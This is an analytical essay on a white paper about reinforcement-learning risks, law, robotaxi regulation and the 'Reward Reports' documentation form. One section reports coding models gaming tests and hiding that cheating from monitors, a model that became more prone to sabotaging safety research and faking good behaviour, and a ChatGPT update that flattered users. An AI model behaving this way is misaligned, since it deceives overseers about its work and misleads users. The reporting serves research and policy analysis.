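For social media, Gilbert and colleagues consider reward hacking the main danger. The recommenders of 2022 had short horizons, which made it hard to distinguish videos people value from videos that merely hold their attention. A longer horizon might fix that, but it might also let a system learn to recognise when a user is about to leave and what would keep them there. The white paper classes such recommendations as disinformation, meaning content intended to mislead. That seems wrong, since an algorithm that maximises watch time can do the harm without any intent to mislead.

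Power grids look more promising, because physics largely determines how electricity flows. Google had already used RL to cool its data centers, within safety limits that its operators set. But a grid also includes households, generators and regulators, who may respond to new prices or automatic shutoffs in ways the designers never modelled. For this reason, the white paper classes energy under Goodhart's law. It also describes possible public benefits, such as cheaper power for poorer residents.

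Lambert, a co-author, had been less worried in an earlier sketch for Interconnects. He considered power systems very suitable for RL and rated transport "safe" both on how well engineers can model it and on existing regulation. He treated transport mainly as finding routes through a network, though he warned that autonomous vehicles could make quiet roads unusable for pedestrians. The white paper's assessment is more worrying largely because it counts everyone else on the road as part of the system.

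### Antitrust, liability and administrative law

Gilbert and colleagues looked for existing branches of US law that could handle these risks. Together, their design choices and legal proposals leave one gap.

| Design choice | Risk | Type of feedback | Branch of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Inappropriate flow | All three | None given |
| Rewards | Reward hacking | Behavioral | Liability |
| Pruned information | Regulatory capture | Control | Antitrust |
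| Multiple agents | Goodhart's law | Exo-feedback | Administrative law |

Under the *rule of reason* in antitrust law, courts weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. The group wants a fleet's specification to be judged the same way. Courts could do this only if the company recorded the alternatives it rejected, so the white paper proposes Reward Reports, which document what a system optimises and why.

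Liability for negligence depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a self-driving fleet learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighborhood. The fault might lie with designers who failed to document the behavior, planners who approved the fleet despite a warning, or managers who hid the records. A court could decide more easily if it had a dated record of what each of them knew.

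Administrative law requires public agencies to give reasons for their decisions, but that duty can disappear when a private system takes over the work. The white paper gives the example of software that recommends which businesses to close during a pandemic, where officials don't understand the technical choices and the vendor doesn't understand public health. It adopts a proposal from the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that courts could hold such a system to the same constitutional limits as the government. Courts would ask whether the system performs a traditional and exclusive function of government, whether the state compelled or strongly encouraged its actions, and whether public and private roles are thoroughly entangled.

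The liability proposal is the most convincing, because courts already ask what product makers could have foreseen. The link between antitrust and control feedback rests on little more than the word "control", since a thermostat has control feedback but no market power. It is also surprising that the group lists no area of law for inappropriate flow, because this is the only risk it connects to all three types of feedback, and privacy law would be an obvious candidate.

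### How good was the evidence?

In 2022 no RL system ran a city's traffic or a national grid, so the domain cases are forecasts. Gilbert and colleagues cite two disasters to show what could go wrong, but they don't attribute either one to RL.

One example is the blackout that hit South Australia in September 2016. According to the white paper, storms and falling wind-farm output led the grid to draw more power from neighboring Victoria. This overloaded the connection between the two states, cut South Australia off and brought down its whole system. Australia's energy market operator later found that it had not known about the protection settings that made wind farms reduce their output. The operator's model of its own grid was wrong, which supports the white paper's point about unmodelled behavior, although the settings were fixed and not learned by a machine.

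The other is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The white paper attributes it to trading algorithms reacting to each other's optimized policies. But the study it cites, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, describes a large automated program selling stock-index futures, and reports that the busiest high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The selling program followed a fixed rule that tied its pace to recent trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. This is what the group calls control feedback, and it requires no learning.

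Gilbert and colleagues reply that RL matters as a metaphor as well as a technique. They say companies use it as a picture of how to automate human judgment, so the warnings also apply to what the group calls "human-driven RL", where engineers adjust the system themselves. This keeps the examples relevant but weakens the claim that RL is special. If fixed rules and human engineers produce the same failures, lawmakers should regulate large-scale optimization in general. The group partly accepts this, since it recommends its documentation for systems beyond RL.

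### Robotaxis in 2026

Companies have built driverless taxi fleets without having to write down a complete definition of good driving. In December 2022 researchers at Waymo, the leading American operator, reported on a policy trained both by imitating human drivers and through RL in simulation. It failed at least 38 percent less often in the hardest scenarios than a policy trained by imitation alone. The reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. The policy learned the rest from the recorded drivers, including any habits they had at four-way stops. Because many of the system's values come from this data, the reward function is a less complete guide to them than the white paper suggests.

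Regulators have been more active than a theory of capture would predict. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the company then filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from every California freeway on November 11, and the company paused freeway rides in all its markets.

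Cones and patrol cars are local signals like those in the four-way stop example. The public accounts don't establish whether the cars missed these signals or misjudged them, so pruned information is only one possible explanation. The location fits poorly with Gilbert's view. He treated highways as the simple case, where a fleet might not threaten the public interest, and worried about city streets, but California stopped the freeway service and left the street service running.

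Waymo's defense resembles Amazon's. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Both can be right, because cars with a low average crash rate can still be unusually dangerous to road workers. Gilbert and colleagues wanted public officials to decide how much weight to give such dangers, and here they did. But the DMV acted after the cars had entered the work zones, and its conditions for lifting the ban concern how the cars respond to hazards, not what Waymo trains them to optimise.

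Gilbert's worry about market power has held up better. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, warns that economies of scale and network effects could leave one company in charge of much of the transport system. It recommends open entry, a ban on contracts that lock riders in, and transparent fares that do not depend on who the rider is. This argument relies on ordinary economics rather than RL. The article adds that a state can regulate a few fleet owners far more easily than millions of motorists, an advantage to which Gilbert gave less attention. States may be running out of time to set such rules. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company could expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego.

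### Reward hacking in language models

The clearest evidence of reward hacking has come from language models trained to program, a field the white paper did not cover. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that, during RL training on programming tasks, learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests could run. When they penalized it for writing out such plans in its reasoning, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning them. That November, Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat in this way also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to behave well.

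These results confirm the technical warning but are not examples of a political disagreement, because everyone involved wanted working code and the tests failed to measure whether it worked.

An update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 more closely matches the white paper's forecast for social media. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the new signal had weakened an older one that kept flattery in check. Many people like agreeable answers, so deciding how much agreement is too much requires a judgment about what the product is for. OpenAI made that judgment alone, both when it released the update and when it withdrew it.

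## Reward Reports: documenting what a system optimises

The Reward Report is a form Gilbert's group created for developers to explain a system's reward before release and to revise that explanation as results come in. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation in 2025, after it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It described what it had added to the reward and why that had gone wrong.

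### What datasheets and model cards leave out

Machine learning already had two well-known forms of documentation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed *datasheets*, which describe what a dataset contains and how it was collected. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had proposed *model cards*, which describe a trained model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups. Mitchell's team demonstrated the idea on software that detects smiles in photos.

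A developer can complete both forms without recording what the system optimises, which alternatives the designers rejected, or what changed after release. Gilbert and colleagues thought a new model card for every version would not be enough, because a card doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. A company can also replace the model behind an app without changing anything the customer sees.

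A developer could add those questions to a model card. The better argument for a separate form is that many products combine several models. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, use the example of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022. Besides its language model, it had components for searching the web, screening messages for safety and filtering out feedback from hostile users. A separate card for each component would not explain how the components affected one another.

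### Six parts and a changelog

The Reward Report template has 26 headings, which Gilbert and colleagues group into six parts.

| Part | What the designer records | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to reach them | Who completed this report? |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics and known failures | Which metrics do you monitor but leave out of the reward, and why? |
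| Institutional interface | The people and agencies involved | Can users contest the system's decisions? |
| Implementation | The reward, data and algorithm | If the reward has several terms, how did you decide their weights? |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | How much do tests before release tell you about the system in use? |
| System maintenance | Plans for review, and a log of changes | What events would make you revisit this report? |

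The last part, the changelog, matters most because designers must use it to record each later change and the reason for it, whereas they could complete the first five parts once and file them away. Gilbert and colleagues call it the key difference from other documentation. The update triggers determine who can force a review. One trigger they suggest is a demand from a group of stakeholders with the power to order an audit, which would give dissenters a formal way to influence the design.

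Their best illustration is an invented one. Project Flow is a real research tool for simulating traffic, and the group imagined that California's transport department, Caltrans, had used it to smooth traffic at a freeway exit between Oakland and Berkeley. An RL controller advises automated cars on lanes and speeds. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = 25-|25-v_t|-0.1\sum_i \max(0,\,1-g_{i,t})$$

Here $v_t$ is the speed of traffic, 25 metres per second is the speed the designers want, and $g_{i,t}$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The reward falls when a gap is below one second, and the weight on that penalty is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the cars follow at half a second, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1, or 19.9. Two cars following dangerously closely therefore reduce the reward by the same amount as slowing traffic by a tenth of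 a metre per second. Readers can work this out only because the report includes the formula and its weights.

In the imagined changelog, Caltrans starts the system in January 2021 and lengthens the controlled stretch of road in February, after disappointing results. In April, Caltrans notices that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles, so it begins to monitor them but does not change the reward. By June, residents of neighboring Emeryville are complaining about trucks on their streets. Officials consult the log, trace the trucks to the controller and set up a task force.

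The story shows how a dated record could help, and how easily it can contain errors. The changelog dates the discovery of the diesel problem to version 0.4, in April, but the section on known failures dates it to version 0.3, in February. Such dates would matter in the hypothetical negligence cases in the white paper. The residents also cannot call a meeting themselves and have to persuade a city department to call one.

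### Chatbots in the language of reinforcement learning

Gilbert and colleagues designed the form for any system that developers keep retraining, so they had to translate chatbots into RL terms. The *state* is the conversation so far. The *observation* is the part of the conversation that fits in the context window, the most text the model can process at once. The *action* is the chatbot's reply, and the user's next message produces a new state. The *reward* includes any score that shapes the model, such as its accuracy at predicting text during training or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

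They also mistakenly equate the context window with the time horizon. The window limits how much of the past the model can use, while the horizon in their own formula sets how much of the future counts. A chatbot that drew on hundreds of pages of conversation, but was scored only on whether the user liked each reply, would have a long window and a horizon of one step. A developer who followed the paper's translation could report a long horizon for a system whose training ignored every lasting effect on users.

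The reward is hard to document for chatbots trained with RL from human feedback (RLHF). Developers pay people to compare pairs of replies, use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that scores replies, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that finished chatbots get heavy scrutiny, while developers have rarely released or rigorously evaluated the reward models. Lambert complained on Interconnects that labs consider a reward model good if it improves the chatbot, whether or not it represents people's preferences accurately.

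Lambert and colleagues trace the problem to the history of RLHF. Engineers developed the mathematics of RL for tasks where success is clearly defined, such as running a machine on the least energy. Psychologists contributed the idea of reward, and economists and philosophers contributed the idea that a number can represent what somebody wants. RLHF combines all three, although preferences change over time and people have preferences about their own preferences and each other's. Some economists doubt that preferences can be measured at all.

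A standard formula for training reward models shows what gets lost. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two replies, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose 60 percent of the paid workers always prefer a blunt answer to a medical question, and 40 percent always prefer a gentle one. The reward model fits these choices by scoring the blunt answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and training then pushes the chatbot towards bluntness for everybody. The gap would be the same if every worker were undecided and picked the blunt answer 60 percent of the time. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz had insisted on distinguishing people who are unsure of a standard from people who disagree about it. A single score can't represent that difference, so a useful Reward Report would also have to describe who made the comparisons, what instructions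 they had and how often they disagreed.

Lambert and colleagues propose questions for developers about the data, the reward model and the optimization. Gilbert also co-wrote a wider survey of the method's weaknesses with Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers have since added more RL. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on automatically checkable tasks, such as math and code puzzles, as a major new stage that became standard in 2025. For that stage, at least, a developer can state the reward precisely, but it can still be the wrong reward, as when coding models cheat on their tests.

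### The BlenderBot 3 report

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 is the main example in the Reward Reports paper. The group compiled its report on the chatbot from Meta's publications, with some help from Meta's team. Meta had been unusually open, releasing the 175-billion-parameter language model to researchers and letting users click on a message to see whether the chatbot had searched the web or used its memory of earlier conversations.

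Most of the report repeats Meta's own results. For example, paid testers rated the largest version knowledgeable 46 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for BlenderBot 2. Gilbert and colleagues add a useful discussion of whether such results mean much. Users gave a positive rating to only 4 percent of messages from the largest version. They marked 1.15 percent as off topic and 1.1 percent as nonsensical, and made other complaints even less often, so more than nine in ten messages received no rating. The researchers suspect that people rate only the best and worst replies. If so, the chatbot may have been much worse than its ratings suggested, and Meta planned to use those ratings for further training.

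The report is weakest on the reward. It lists users' ratings and several safety classifiers as performance metrics, but elsewhere describes the reward as minimising safety risk, which a chatbot could do by refusing to discuss anything. The group identified three possible goals (good conversation, learning from feedback, or a sustainable mix of the two within safety limits) and could not determine which one Meta put first. The entry for the RL environment, which should describe the states, observations and actions, begins "Online environment, personal computers." The entries for measurement and engineering tricks are blank.

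The group also could not find out how often Meta would retrain the model, how it would weigh users' ratings against paid workers' labels, what would make it take the chatbot offline, or who could veto the chatbot's operation. Meta had not specified what would trigger an update. As of January 2023 it had not updated the chatbot, so the changelog contains advice to the designers and news of a different Meta model.

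The public can use these gaps to decide what to ask Meta. But a reader can't tell whether a gap exists because Meta never considered the question, Meta kept the answer confidential, or the group failed to research it.

The report on MovieLens, a film recommender that University of Minnesota researchers launched in 1997, is more complete because MovieLens's operators had published a detailed history. MovieLens scores each film by adding 0.9 times its rank on predicted rating to 0.1 times its rank on recent popularity, with both ranks running from 0 to 1, and lists the highest scores first. A film ranked 0.95 on predicted rating and 0.2 on popularity scores 0.875, so it appears below a film ranked 0.9 on both, which scores 0.9.

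Version 4.0 added popularity to the formula in November 2014. Its changelog entry covers the new rating buttons, the choice of recommender and the source of the movie posters, but not the change to the reward. This is a serious omission because the document is meant to track what the system optimises.

### Who has used the form?

The published paper contains four reports, on BlenderBot 3, MovieLens, Project Flow and DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. The group and its helpers wrote all of them, and no developer appears to have adopted the format for its own product. Gilbert and colleagues advertised on the project's website for interns to help write more, and invited contributions through the code-sharing site GitHub.

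The Mozilla Foundation gave the project an award from a fund for AI auditing tools. In *Reward Reports*, the foundation's profile of the project, Gilbert described plans for an interface where users could report odd behavior, and for tracking effects such as changes in the mental health of people who spend hours a day on social media. The template alone can't produce evidence of such effects. A developer would need long-term studies of its users, which are expensive and raise privacy problems.

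Lambert taught the form in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, part of an online course from Hugging Face. He wrote that companies face so little regulation that "the burden of documentation falls on the public." The paper had made designers responsible for documentation, with good reason, because outsiders could not fill in the most important entries in the BlenderBot report. The analysis of preferences has lasted better than the form, and Lambert based the first half of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* on it.

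The work and risk involved may help explain the lack of adoption. In the Project Flow example, three public agencies meet about every six weeks to discuss one freeway exit. A company that changes its chatbot every few weeks would have to repeat much of this work, and a candid list of known failures could help its competitors and anyone suing it. The white paper's liability proposal would add to the legal risk by making the reports useful in court.

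### What developers publish now

Large AI developers publish several documents that overlap with the six parts, although there is no evidence that Gilbert's proposal influenced them. *System cards* are long reports on a model's abilities and risks, and correspond mainly to the evaluation part. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos even though it released the model only to selected partners. Developers usually publish a new card for each new model, which resembles the series of model cards that Gilbert's group considered inadequate.

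Behavior specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude come closer to documenting optimization intent, because they describe how the companies want their models to behave and why. But they don't describe the rewards used in training or how the company weighted them, so a reader can't check whether the training matches the stated intent. This matters because training can produce behavior the company didn't intend, as it did in OpenAI's flattery episode.

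The closest match is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and to keep this up to date. The wording didn't originate with Gilbert's group, because the European Commission's draft of April 2021 used nearly the same phrase for high-risk systems ten months before the white paper. Gilbert and colleagues cite that draft but complain that such frameworks are often written as if systems don't change. The duty to update the documents answers part of this complaint.

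Developers must give these documents to regulators on request but don't have to publish them. This protects trade secrets better than a public Reward Report would, but users and other affected people can't use the documents to challenge the design. Enabling such challenges was one of the group's main aims.

### Self-reporting and outside checks

Developers often leave the awkward parts of voluntary documentation empty. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. A longer form would probably have the same problem.

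Mandatory forms can be just as uninformative. Mehta and colleagues examined a Canadian government assessment of software for analysing employee reviews. The assessment consisted largely of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision were very high, and included little about the design choices that might cause harm. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in their own words, but two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment found the social network Weibo's filing on its list of trending searches so general that "an observer with no knowledge of this specific algorithm could guess it."

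The older model for such documents is the environmental impact statement, which US law has required for major federal projects since 1970. Mehta and colleagues found that agencies had to answer every public comment, which made their decisions more transparent, but that the statements often served to justify projects rather than hold anyone accountable. The number of comments also grew, and one project received about 59,000 in 2020.

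The three authors apply this lesson to Gilbert's own proposal. They concede that Reward Reports don't track a system's performance over time, and suggest sorting users' comments by standard measures such as accuracy, bias and toxicity, then using the results to update each report. This would make a large volume of feedback manageable. But standard measures are better at capturing complaints about performance than dissent, and they have no category for the view that police should not search faces at all, however accurate the software.

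In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted Reward Reports to be part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields. Third parties would be able to audit design choices instead of having to rely on companies' honesty. Gilbert and colleagues also hoped algorithm designers would eventually need public certification, as civil engineers do.
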